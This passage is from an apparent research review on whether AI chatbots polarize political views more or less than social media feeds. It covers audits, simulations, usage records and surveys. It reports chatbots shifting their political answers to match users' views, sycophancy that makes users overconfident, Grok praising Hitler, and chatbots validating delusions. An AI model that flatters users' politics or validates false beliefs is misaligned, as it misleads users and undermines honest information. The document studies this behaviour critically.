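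The models adapted their answers much less where the evidence or a moral consensus is strong. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position with every user, and Grok conceded the most to climate skeptics. All six adapted when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can take the user's side, and their restraint on other topics reflects how companies build them. This pattern fits Matthews's example of Grok contradicting conservatives about a video. Chatbots may give people of both parties much the same facts but still adapt on questions of value, where much issue polarization lies.

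#### Users who try to win

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used longer, more combative conversations in *AI Pandering*. They had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a cranky, a curious and a sympathetic version. The characters discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved toward the character's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts.

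These figures show what a determined user can get a chatbot to say. The researchers instructed each character to debate the chatbot, try to change its position, and stop once the character had succeeded or decided that it never would. Few people use a chatbot for this purpose. A language model following such instructions may also argue more patiently than a person would.

How much a chatbot's answers differ between users of different politics depends heavily on what the user does. In the Princeton audit, the user asked a neutral question, and her history barely changed the answer. Timoneda's users, by contrast, had just explained their views when they demanded a verdict, and Bisbee and colleagues' characters kept arguing with the chatbot.

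### A simulation in which hardliners become more moderate

Burn-Murdoch reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same products. According to Hvylya, he had each chatbot discuss each of 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He assigned them to chatbots using YouGov polling on which platforms each party's supporters prefer.

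Grok pulled conversations toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them by similar amounts toward the center-left. This nudged most users toward the chatbot's position, but nudged hardliners on the chatbot's own side back toward the middle. Burn-Murdoch stresses in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that hardliners on both sides became less extreme on average, even when the chatbots had information about their leanings.

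According to Rosen-Birch's criticism in UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new position as a weighted average, with 80 percent for the user's original view and 20 percent for the chatbot's reply. He did not observe anyone changing their mind. He justified the weights by citing a large experiment on persuasion, but the chatbots in that experiment had instructions to persuade people. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about gun laws might move far less than a fifth of the way toward its answer, or not at all.

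#### Why both results can be right

The weighted average shows how Princeton's finding and Burn-Murdoch's can both hold. If a user stands at *x* and the chatbot's answer is at *a*, her new position is 0.8*x* + 0.2*a*. For two users, it follows that:

new gap = 0.8 × (gap between the users) + 0.2 × (gap between their answers)

Users with different politics move closer together whenever the chatbot's answers to them are closer together than their own views. Personalization weakens this convergence by widening the gap between the answers, but it pushes users further apart only when that gap is larger than the one between their views.

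In this example, a strong conservative starts at 1 on Timoneda's abortion scale and a strong liberal at 9. These starting points are invented, but the first two rows of answers are GPT-5.5's averages, the first for users who had revealed nothing and the second for strong partisans.

| Answers that the two users receive | Conservative's new position | Liberal's new position | Gap (8 at the start) |
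|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 for both | 2.2 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| 4.8 and 8.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 8.4 |

In the middle row, the chatbot gives each user an answer that suits her better, and the two users still move toward each other. An auditor who compares that row with the first will report that personalization keeps people further apart, while one who compares it with the starting gap of 8 will report that the chatbot brings them together. The Princeton study compared two settings of one chatbot, as the first auditor does, and Burn-Murdoch compared users' views before and after a conversation, as the second does. The same reasoning explains how Conlon and Schwardmann's flattering chatbot could reduce disagreement among real people.

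The parties can still move apart when their hardliners become more moderate. Suppose Republicans use a chatbot whose answers average 6.5 on a 10-point scale, and Democrats use one whose answers average 3.5. A hardline Republican at 9 moves to 8.5, and a hardline Democrat at 1 moves to 1.5. But a moderate Republican at 6 moves to 6.1 and a moderate Democrat at 4 moves to 3.9, so the gap between them grows from 2.0 to 2.2. If most people are moderates who choose a chatbot from their own side, the average gap between the parties could widen even as hardliners in both become less extreme.

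What counts as moderate also depends on the survey. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objects that the questions Burn-Murdoch used were meant to bring out differences between the parties, and that their leftmost position was roughly Barack Obama's. If this one critic's reading of the data is correct, some of the movement "away from the extremes" was movement away from mainstream Democratic opinion.

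Both results are therefore better evidence of what chatbots say than of how their answers affect people's views. The Princeton result comes from real accounts and shows a small slant toward the user's politics. The simulation suggests that chatbots' answers are usually closer to the middle than committed partisans are, but the size of the answers' effect on users is an assumption.

### Whether rival chatbots could drift apart

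Chatbots' answers on political opinions are not very similar, so it may matter which one people of each party use. According to Digital Trends, The Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers to 80 percent of the Post's questions, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Answers can also change when companies update their models. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

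Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe how such differences could grow without any company intending it. Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots. Each company then trains its model on the reactions of its own users, so the models' answers move apart, and the new differences give people more reason to choose by party. The researchers call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral. The evidence for its links is of very different kinds:

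| Link | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|
| Politics influences which chatbot people choose | People, in an experiment |
| One party's feedback changes how a model answers | Real models trained on synthetic feedback |
| Users notice the new differences and sort themselves further | No direct test |
| The links reinforce one another over time | Simulation |

#### Choosing a chatbot

In an experiment by Michael Heseltine and colleagues, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose which one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accuracy.

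Participants also returned to a model they had previously preferred in 71 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected from a random pick among four. Figures that Törnberg and colleagues derive from the experiment imply that the rate was about 77 percent for participants who saw brand names and about 65 percent for those who saw neutral labels. Most of this loyalty therefore did not depend on the brand. It may not have been political either, since a person may return to a chatbot because it writes well.

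People can sort themselves by politics much more when chatbots are deliberately made to lean left or right. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with such fact-checking chatbots, in which 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Outside an experiment, price, quality and which assistant comes with a phone may matter more than politics.

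#### Learning from one party

To test the second link, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on feedback from synthetic audiences. One audience was 90 percent Democratic and 10 percent Republican, and the other was the reverse. For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight candidate answers. A synthetic Democrat preferred the answer most popular among Democrats in Pew Research Center surveys and rejected the least popular one, and a synthetic Republican did the same with Republican opinion. The training made preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely.

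The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, with no information about the user. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each model. On average, the two copies chose different answers to 40.9 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained by the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were on average more popular with Democrats.

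Some of the change spread to subjects that the feedback did not cover. When the researchers removed all training questions on one area, such as foreign policy, and tested the copies only on that area, the Qwen copies gave different answers to 39.8 percent of questions on average. The spread was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

The 12-to-41-percent range comes from training with an audience split 90 to 10, which is far more partisan than the choices in Heseltine's experiment suggest a real audience would be, and from testing on the most divisive questions available. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1 percent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Mistral. The synthetic Democrats also all ranked answers the same way, whereas real Democrats disagree with one another and seldom rate a chatbot on its politics.

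Chance also contributes to these percentages. Two copies can answer differently after training even if their audiences were identical. The main experiment included no such pair for comparison, so it had no equivalent of Princeton's repeated answers. The consistent partisan direction of the differences is therefore stronger evidence than the share of answers that differed.

#### Pooling the feedback

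A company, or several together, could break the second link by training every model on feedback from the whole population. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from a cross-section of the public. The copies differed on 31.9 percent of questions when their feedback was fully separate. This fell to 21.3 percent when a quarter of the feedback was pooled, 16.9 percent at half, 10.0 percent at three-quarters and 3.8 percent when all of it was pooled.

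The researchers ran each condition only once. A companion test included the same condition, with separate feedback from 20 synthetic users per question, and produced a divergence of 26.9 percent instead of 31.9, so a difference of 5 points can arise by chance. The drop to 3.8 percent is far larger, so pooling almost certainly worked for this model. The researchers designed the companion test to show that more feedback from the same audience drives copies further apart. Divergence rose from 20.6 percent with 10 synthetic users to 26.9 with 20 and 32.9 with 50, but these steps are hardly bigger than the 5-point difference between the two runs of the same condition.

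Pooling also requires someone to decide whose preferences the common target should represent. A company that pools only its own users' feedback does not solve the problem if most of those users are from one party. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data or common evaluation standards, but they expect companies to resist in order to protect their data and distinguish their products.

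#### Closing the loop in a simulation

No experiment has followed people and chatbots through repeated rounds of choice and training. The researchers simulated this with an agent-based model, a computer program in which many artificial individuals follow simple rules. It had 5,000 users and four chatbots, each with a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Users tended to choose a chatbot close to their own position, and each chatbot then updated its position, *z*, according to this rule:

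new *z* = *z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*

Here *f* is the average feedback from the chatbot's current users, *η* is how strongly the chatbot responds to it, and *λ* is how strongly the company pulls the chatbot back toward neutral. In the main simulation, *η* was 0.05 and *λ* was 0.01. A chatbot at 0.05 whose users' feedback averages 0.32 would move to about 0.063 in one round. If its users stayed the same, it would settle at about 0.27. With a stronger pull toward neutral (*λ* = 0.05), it would settle at 0.16. With pooled feedback that averages zero, it would return to the center.

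In the simulation, a chatbot that moved right attracted more right-leaning users, whose feedback moved it further right. Small random differences at the start determined which chatbots ended up on the left and which on the right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each chatbot learned from random users instead of its own, most of the divergence disappeared.

The chatbots drifted apart only if users cared enough about political fit and the chatbots responded strongly enough to feedback compared with the pull toward neutral. Heseltine's experiment cannot show whether real users care enough, because a 19.9-point gap in choices could mean that people react strongly to a slight political difference between chatbots, or half as strongly to a difference twice as large. Törnberg and colleagues found that plausible values for users' sensitivity to political fit fell on both sides of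 the threshold for drifting apart, and the main simulation used a value near the top of the range. They say the spiral could happen but do not predict that it will.

A company could also keep users of both parties by training one model to answer them differently. The researchers tried this once with each of their three main models, labeling every piece of feedback with the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 percent of new questions, and Qwen to only 3 to 4 percent. Mistral had diverged least when trained on separate audiences, so a model that diverges little under one kind of training may diverge readily under the other. If rival companies trained their chatbots this way, an auditor who asks every question anonymously could find that the chatbots answer alike and miss that each one answers Democrats and Republicans differently.

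## Usage records, surveys and case reports

Differences in what chatbots tell Republicans and Democrats matter only to the extent that people ask chatbots about politics. Records of real conversations suggest that about one in 25 touches on politics. Users mostly want something explained or written, and they seldom say what they think.

### What people ask

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analyzed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, spanning April 2023 to October 2025. Overall, 3.9 percent had some political content, but the share depended heavily on how the conversations became public.

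| Collection | How conversations entered it | Conversations | Share with political content | Share of political conversations in which the user took a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People used a public ChatGPT service after agreeing to the collection and release of their conversations | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | People tried out or compared models on a public testing site | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
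| ShareChat | Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity created public links to their conversations | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

None of the three collections is a random sample of chatbot users. People who know that strangers may read a conversation might avoid sensitive subjects, and people who share a link have usually picked a conversation they think is worth reading. Zu therefore treats the figures as descriptions of the collections and does not estimate how often chatbot users in general discuss politics.

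Zu also defines politics broadly, counting questions about how a government benefit works and requests to draft a complaint to an agency. A language model sorted the messages, and when Zu checked 3,000 of them by hand, the model had wrongly included political-sounding messages more often than it had missed political ones. Only 4.8 percent of WildChat's political conversations were about elections and voting.

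Across the three collections, users asked for information or an explanation in 65 percent of political messages, for help with writing in 13 percent, and for help with a document, such as a summary or translation, in 12 percent. They expressed an opinion or made an argument in only 9 percent, which limits how often a chatbot can agree with a user's politics. In WildChat, users took a political position in about 0.27 percent of all conversations. A chatbot that remembers a user's politics can tailor its answers even when the user states no opinion, but the Princeton audit found that this effect was small.

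ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even if only one in a thousand contained a political opinion, that would be about 18 million a week. Politics also comes up more often in long conversations. In WildChat, it appeared in 2.6 percent of conversations with one user message and 12.4 percent of those with eleven or more.

For comparison, Zu cites Meta's report that political content made up about 6 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020, and less than 3 percent according to a later analysis. The percentages for chatbots and Facebook are similar, but they measure different things. At 6 percent, someone who scrolls past 100 posts in a few minutes sees six political ones without asking for any. A chatbot user might go weeks without a political conversation and then spend half an hour on one.

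### The night the result came in

Users became more opinionated when the 2024 presidential election was decided. Zu compared WildChat conversations from shortly before and shortly after the Associated Press called the race for Donald Trump on November 6. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden jump at that moment probably came from the result.

The share of conversations with political content rose by 3.9 percentage points in the United States and 1.0 point elsewhere. Within American political conversations, the share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4. The positions Americans took also became more extreme. Outside the United States, Zu found no clear change in any of these three measures. The increase in position-taking was just as large in American political conversations that were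 not about the election.

The timing is less exact than the method suggests. Zu still found increases after moving the cutoff six hours earlier, probably because many people could see where the count was heading before the official call. Zu also compared conversations rather than following the same people over time. Users with strong feelings may have been more likely to bring up politics that night, even if nobody's views had changed.

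The chatbot did not cause the shift. Zu analyzed only what users wrote, so the results don't show whether the replies calmed users or angered them. Zu calls how heated users' language is "affective polarization," but an angry message doesn't measure how warmly its author feels toward each party. The finding is relevant to sycophancy because users give a chatbot few political opinions to agree with in an ordinary week and many more just after an election.

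### Why survey estimates differ so much

Surveys give very different estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, only 8 percent said they were using chatbots to find information about the coming midterm elections, as Van Green reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). In a March survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 percent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that 44 percent do at least sometimes.

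Other estimates fall in between. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13 percent of adults use chatbots to get news. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll in which 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

Much of the difference comes from the questions. Pew's October question was about one set of elections, while Verasight's covered politics in general. Verasight also asked people to choose their reasons for "using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics," and one option was that they never did so. Someone who had checked a single rumor months earlier could reasonably have chosen "fact-checking."

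Estimates also depend on whether rare use counts. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2 percent of adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely. The total is 25 percent with the rare users and 9 percent without them.

A third difference is whether a percentage describes chatbot users or the wider population. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that the 8 percent of adults in the October survey amounts to 15 percent of chatbot users. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32 percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had looked for information relevant to their vote.

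Some figures near 40 percent measure something else. In Pew's October survey, 40 percent of the Americans who used chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, but that is about 3 percent of all adults. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites Pew as finding that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, on any subject. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) attributes a similar figure to Pew but applies it to chatbot users, who are about half of adults.

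The higher survey estimates are compatible with the small share of political conversations in Zu's records, because many people may use chatbots for politics but do so rarely. People may also underreport their use. Anchor Change, a newsletter, points out that voters who read an AI-written summary above their search results will usually think they just googled something.

The most common purposes in the October survey were finding out where candidates stood (76 percent of those who used chatbots for election information) and checking claims from elsewhere (71 percent). These practical requests can lead users to reveal their politics. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, and that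 he leans left on immigration.

ChatGPT summarized the Republican senator's record on immigration. It told Johnson that it had found less about her Democratic opponent's views and had avoided assuming she held the usual Democratic ones. Such an answer gives a voter no reason to think the parties are further apart than they are. Johnson nevertheless called ChatGPT "a people pleaser." Rafael Batista, who developed the mathematical model of agreeable evidence with Griffiths, told NPR that voters could become more confident in this way without learning much.

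### Political comments on Reddit after ChatGPT

A private answer can also become public. In Verasight's survey, 8 percent of adults said they used chatbots to gather information to win an argument. If they post what they find, other people will see it as a fellow user's opinion.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied whether large language models have changed political discussion, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments became more conservative, while comments on both sides became slightly less hostile.

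#### How the comparison works

Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so the researchers could not compare people who had it with people who did not. They used the previous year as a comparison instead:

effect = (winter 2022–23 − fall 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − fall 2021)

If comments usually become more partisan in winter, the second difference removes that seasonal change. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that, without ChatGPT, the change from fall to winter would have been the same in both years.

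The researchers scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. The phrase "gun violence" moved a comment's score to the left, and "gas prices" moved it to the right. Liberals' comments moved about 0.003 to the left, and conservatives' comments moved about as far to the right. Wang and colleagues say this shift is enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Such a small shift can do this only because most comments score very close to zero.

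The assumption about the two years is open to doubt because the United States held midterm elections in November 2022 but not in November 2021. The researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates, including one three weeks earlier, around the time of the midterms, and found no polarization. This makes the election a less likely cause but does not rule out events from December onward, such as the House committee's referral of Trump for prosecution.

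How the researchers labeled people as liberal or conservative could also have produced some of the result. They based the labels on comments from June through November 2021, which includes the fall of the comparison year. Suppose a woman with moderate views happened to use several Republican phrases that fall. She would be labeled a conservative, and when her comments returned to normal in winter, she would seem to move toward the center. This would not happen a year later, because the fall 2022 comments played no part in the labels. Subtracting the first year's movement toward the center would then make ChatGPT appear to have pushed her away from it.

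An error of this kind would appear suddenly at the end of November. It would also be largest among people who comment rarely, since a label based on a few comments is unreliable. Wang and colleagues found both patterns and attribute them to ChatGPT. They may be right, but labels based only on comments from before September 2021 would give a more convincing test.

#### Comments and beliefs

Even if ChatGPT made the comments more partisan, this would not show that anyone's beliefs changed, as the researchers acknowledge. A liberal who asks ChatGPT to improve her comment may post a more liberal version than she would have written, with no change in her opinion. People who seldom comment may also post more when writing becomes easier, which changes who is commenting on the forum.

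Wang and colleagues think the polarization came from replies. Comments that looked AI-written tended to move from the commenter's usual position toward that of the post they answered. This made replies to the commenter's own side more partisan and replies to the other side more moderate, but the first effect was larger. A sycophantic chatbot would produce this pattern if people pasted in a post and asked for a reply.

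However, the researchers had to use features such as length and predictability to guess which comments were AI-written. Their main detection tool gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being human, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The comments it flagged probably include many that people wrote in a formal style, so the evidence about replies is weak.

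Hostility fell only slightly, by about 0.002 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, where the average score was 0.173. It fell even in comments that looked human-written, so the researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments may have encouraged other people to be politer. Tempers may instead have cooled because the midterm campaign ended. The tests they describe with false release dates checked for changes in slant, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

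Wang and colleagues call the drop in hostility a reduction in affective polarization, but surveys measure affective polarization as the gap between people's feelings toward their own side and toward the other. Conservatives' hostility scores fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. They became slightly less hostile to both groups, which did not narrow the gap in how they treated them.

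### When a chatbot's words become peer information

AI-written comments could make readers think their own party is more extreme than it is. Suppose ten members of a party, who all stand at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, reply to a post whose author stands at 9. Seven write their own replies, at 7. The other three ask a chatbot, which writes replies at 9 to match the post. A reader who takes the ten replies as a fair sample will think her party's average is 7.6, although all ten members still stand at 7.

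The chatbot's answers have become peer information in this example because the reader can't tell where they came from. One commenter in the Reddit data, however, introduced a passage as ChatGPT's advice to Republicans during the fight over electing a speaker of the House, so readers of that comment know they are reading a chatbot's opinion. Without that introduction, the comment would have had no source cue.

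The conversations people choose to share are also unusual. Political content was more than five times as common in the ShareChat collection as in WildChat, and ShareChat users were more than three times as likely to take a position in political conversations. Feeds may therefore make other people's chatbot conversations seem more political and opinionated than they are, much as they exaggerate other people's views.

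Grok's public replies on X work differently, because Grok answers under its own name. Users tag it under posts thousands of times a day to ask whether the posts are true, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*. On one day, it confirmed a claim that air-conditioning companies charge 10 to 20 times what they pay for refrigerant, and rejected a claim that British prime minister Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030.

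Liberals and conservatives who read the same thread see the same answer, so Grok cannot privately tell each side what it wants to hear. But the replies below the answer still show readers what their peers think. If a conservative sees many other conservatives mocking a correction, she may learn that her group rejects it, whatever she thinks of it herself. A public fact-check could therefore help people agree on the facts while the replies still show them how angry the two sides are.

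When a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the company's mistakes also reach everyone. In 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Hitler in public. The Argument's essay predicts that AI will give people a more widely shared view of reality, but notes that this view may not be true.

It is unclear whether these public exchanges bring people together more than they divide them. Nobody has yet tested what people on each side believe after reading the same Grok answer with and without the replies beneath it.

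### What users say about doubt

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organization, asked about 2,000 people in a global survey how chatbots and social media affect their beliefs. CIP divided the participants between two questionnaires and reported the results in *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*.

| | AI chatbots | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Makes me more certain of my important beliefs | 44.5% | 38.5% |
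| Makes me doubt my beliefs | 4.8% | 13.9% |

The difference in doubt is more striking. CIP attributes it to sycophancy, which fits the experiments where agreeable chatbots made people surer of themselves. But a chatbot that gives good evidence for a true belief also makes people more certain of it, and the survey did not check whether people's beliefs were true. Important beliefs may also be about health, religion or work rather than politics.

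Social media may cause more doubt because users meet people who disagree with them, but more doubt does not necessarily mean less polarization. A post from an opponent can make a user both question her position on immigration and dislike her opponents. The survey question covered only doubt.

People are also poor judges of what has influenced them. Participants in the sycophancy experiments, for example, called agreeable chatbots unbiased. The main effect that critics attribute to feeds is a distorted picture of the user's own party, which users may similarly fail to notice. If so, they would have no reason to mention it when a survey asks about their beliefs. Self-reports are therefore a particularly weak way to compare the two media.

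The survey does show that many people feel more confident after using chatbots and few feel less confident. They may not want this effect, since 77.4 percent of respondents agreed that AI should offer other viewpoints or corrections when users discuss inaccurate topics, although 37 percent named validation and understanding as a main benefit of using it.

CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which summarizes seven rounds of surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 55 percent trust AI chatbots but only about 34 percent trust AI companies. The two figures should be closer if people think of a chatbot as its company's spokesperson. Many users apparently do not extend their distrust of the company to its chatbot, so they may not doubt its answers much either.

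### Private escalation

Clinicians and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long, intense chatbot use, and have linked some cases to suicide or violence. These cases are evidence that a person's beliefs can escalate in private, without a feed or a group of like-minded people. In CIP's survey, people more prone to delusional thinking were more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that people around them had dismissed, and to hide from family and therapists how much they used it.

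A political grievance could grow in the same way. But some of the people in these reports might have become ill or radicalized without a chatbot, and a case report cannot show whether they would have. A collection of cases also cannot show how common the problem is, because clinicians and journalists mostly learn about the worst outcomes.

CIP cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07 percent of active ChatGPT users, or some 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may have had the same symptoms before they started using ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't measure political extremism.

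Nearly 60 percent of CIP's respondents knew someone who had shared or shown signs of a deeply concerning experience with a chatbot, counting relatives, coworkers, acquaintances and online contacts. That figure could be this high even if such experiences were rare. If one person in 100 has had one, and everybody knows 90 people well enough to hear about it, the chance of knowing at least one affected person is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 percent.

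Even frequent escalation would not necessarily polarize a society. If one user becomes convinced that he has discovered a new physics and another that her neighbors are spying on her, each has moved far from what other people believe, but their beliefs do not divide them into opposing groups.

Political escalation could drive opposing groups apart, but rare cases have little effect on the averages. If one in every 1,000 members of each party moved 5 points outward on a 10-point scale, each party's average would move by 0.005 points and the gap between them would grow by 0.01. Those few people could still do great harm. They could also affect perceived polarization far out of proportion to their number, because if they post their new beliefs, engagement-based ranking may show the posts to thousands of people who have never had such a conversation with a chatbot.

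## Measurements that would show which effect is larger

A woman who starts asking a chatbot about the news may spend less time on Facebook. Her feelings toward the other party could then change because of what the chatbot tells her, or because she sees fewer angry posts. If she repeats the chatbot's arguments to her friends, their feelings could change too. An estimate of how chatbots affect polarization has to include all of these effects.

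### Adding up the effects

A simple formula for the net effect has three parts:

net effect = *C* + *R* − *s* × *F*

*C* is the chatbot's direct effect on its users. *R* is the effect of what those users pass on to other people, such as comments they write with the chatbot's help. *F* is how much polarization would fall if people stopped using feeds entirely, and *s* is the share of feed time that chatbots replace.

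In an illustrative case, leaving feeds would lower affective polarization by 0.06 SD, so replacing a third of feed time with chatbots would lower it by 0.02 SD. If chatbot use itself raises polarization by 0.03 SD and users carry nothing back to their feeds, the net effect is an increase of 0.01 SD. If chatbots replace no feed time, the increase is 0.03 SD.

In this example, feeds polarize people twice as much as chatbots do, but the spread of chatbots still increases polarization. It would reduce polarization only if chatbots replaced more than half of feed time. Showing that feeds are more polarizing is therefore not enough to show that chatbots will reduce polarization.

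Which effect is larger can also depend on whether researchers compare the two media per user or per minute. According to the Network Science Institute's *How Americans Spend Their Time Online*, social media takes up 25.3 percent of online time on desktop computers and chatbots take up 2.9 percent. If chatbots had half the total effect of social media, these shares would make their effect per minute more than four times as large.

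The trials that reranked people's feeds did not measure *F*, because participants kept using the feeds. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, came closer to measuring it by having people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. Participants' political polarization and knowledge of the news both fell. But they also watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family, so the result includes the effects of these activities as well as the effect of leaving Facebook. Someone who spends the same hours with a chatbot instead may do neither. The formula also treats all feed time as equally polarizing. If a user talks to a chatbot instead of looking at holiday photos but still reads every political post, *s* rises while her polarization hardly falls.

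*R* is the hardest part to measure. The Reddit comments that Wang and colleagues studied became more partisan but less hostile after ChatGPT's release, so its sign may depend on the kind of polarization. A trial that assigns individuals at random will miss *R*, because people in the comparison group also read what chatbot users post. If those posts made everybody angrier, the two groups would still look alike. Researchers would have to assign whole communities at random instead, for example by giving a chatbot to every member of some online forums and to nobody in others. This would take more participants, because members of a forum tend to resemble one another and each additional member adds less information. With forums of 50 people whose answers have a correlation of 0.02, the trial would need about twice as many participants as one that assigns individuals.

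### Whether chatbots replace feeds

So far, chatbots seem to replace search engines more than feeds. The best evidence comes from Comscore, a company that records volunteers' web browsing on their computers. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used these records to compare 2,041 Americans who took up chatbots in late 2022 or 2023 with people who took them up later. From the twentieth week, adopters made 22 percent fewer searches than expected. They also requested 62 more social media pages a week, up from an average of 180, but this increase could easily have been chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 47 percent to a rise of 117 percent, so the data do not rule out the one-third drop in the example.

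Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used similar records for 42,886 households through 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, so the researchers predicted adoption from what each household had browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and based their estimates on that prediction. Adopting ChatGPT lowered the share of browsing spent on search by 18 percentage points and on news by 4 points, and raised the share spent on games by 10 points. The estimated change in social media's share was a rise of 1.4 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −5.5 to 8.3.

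If social media had started with a quarter of browsing time and total browsing had stayed the same, losing a third of the time spent on social media would have lowered its share by about 8 percentage points, which lies outside that interval. This is some evidence against displacement on the scale of the example. However, the method may exaggerate effects, because its results, taken at face value, imply that adopters spent four and a half times as long on leisure sites.

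Blank and colleagues also looked at browsing during the half-hours in which people used ChatGPT. About 80 percent of it was on sites for productive tasks such as schoolwork and job hunting, and Facebook visits were unusually rare. People apparently turn to ChatGPT in the middle of a task, when they might not have been looking at a feed anyway.

Both studies leave out phone use. Someone who asks a chatbot a question on the bus may well be doing so instead of watching TikTok, and neither dataset would show it. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the systematic evidence on how chatbots change people's use of the web as limited.

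Chatbots currently take up too little time to replace a third of the average person's feed use, at least on computers. If every minute of chatbot use in the Network Science Institute's figures had come from social media, people would have cut their time on feeds by only about a tenth. The net effect in the example would then be +0.024. That could change, because chatbot visits are growing by 44 percent a year and social media visits by 6 percent, according to Similarweb figures in The Decoder's *AI chatbot traffic grows seven times faster than social media*. But social media still gets four times as many visits, and its growth is a sign that chatbots have not yet drawn many people away.

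If chatbots mostly replace search and news, the formula also needs a term for each of those. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) suggests that people who switch from a search engine to a chatbot learn roughly as much about politics. Their polarization could still change, for example if search results show them headlines from both sides and the chatbot tends to agree with them.

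### The same argument from three sources

An experiment could test whether a chatbot's private answer affects people differently from a feed. Participants from both parties would read a slanted case about immigration, with the same six arguments in the same order in all three formats. One group would see the arguments as six posts by members of their own party, a second as a company assistant's answer to a question about immigration, and a third as the assistant's summary of what people in their party think. Half of each group would read a case that favored their own side, and half a case that favored the opposing side. A comparison group would read about something unrelated.

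Researchers would then ask where each participant stands and where she thinks her party stands. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the experiment with party-labeled chatbots, shows why both questions are necessary. Participants changed their estimates of the parties' positions but hardly changed their own. To discourage careless answers, researchers could pay participants for estimates close to the results of a real survey of their party.

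The arguments in the dispute make different predictions about a case that favors the reader's own side:

| If this is right | Posts by her party | Assistant's own answer | Assistant's summary of her party |
|---|---|---|---|
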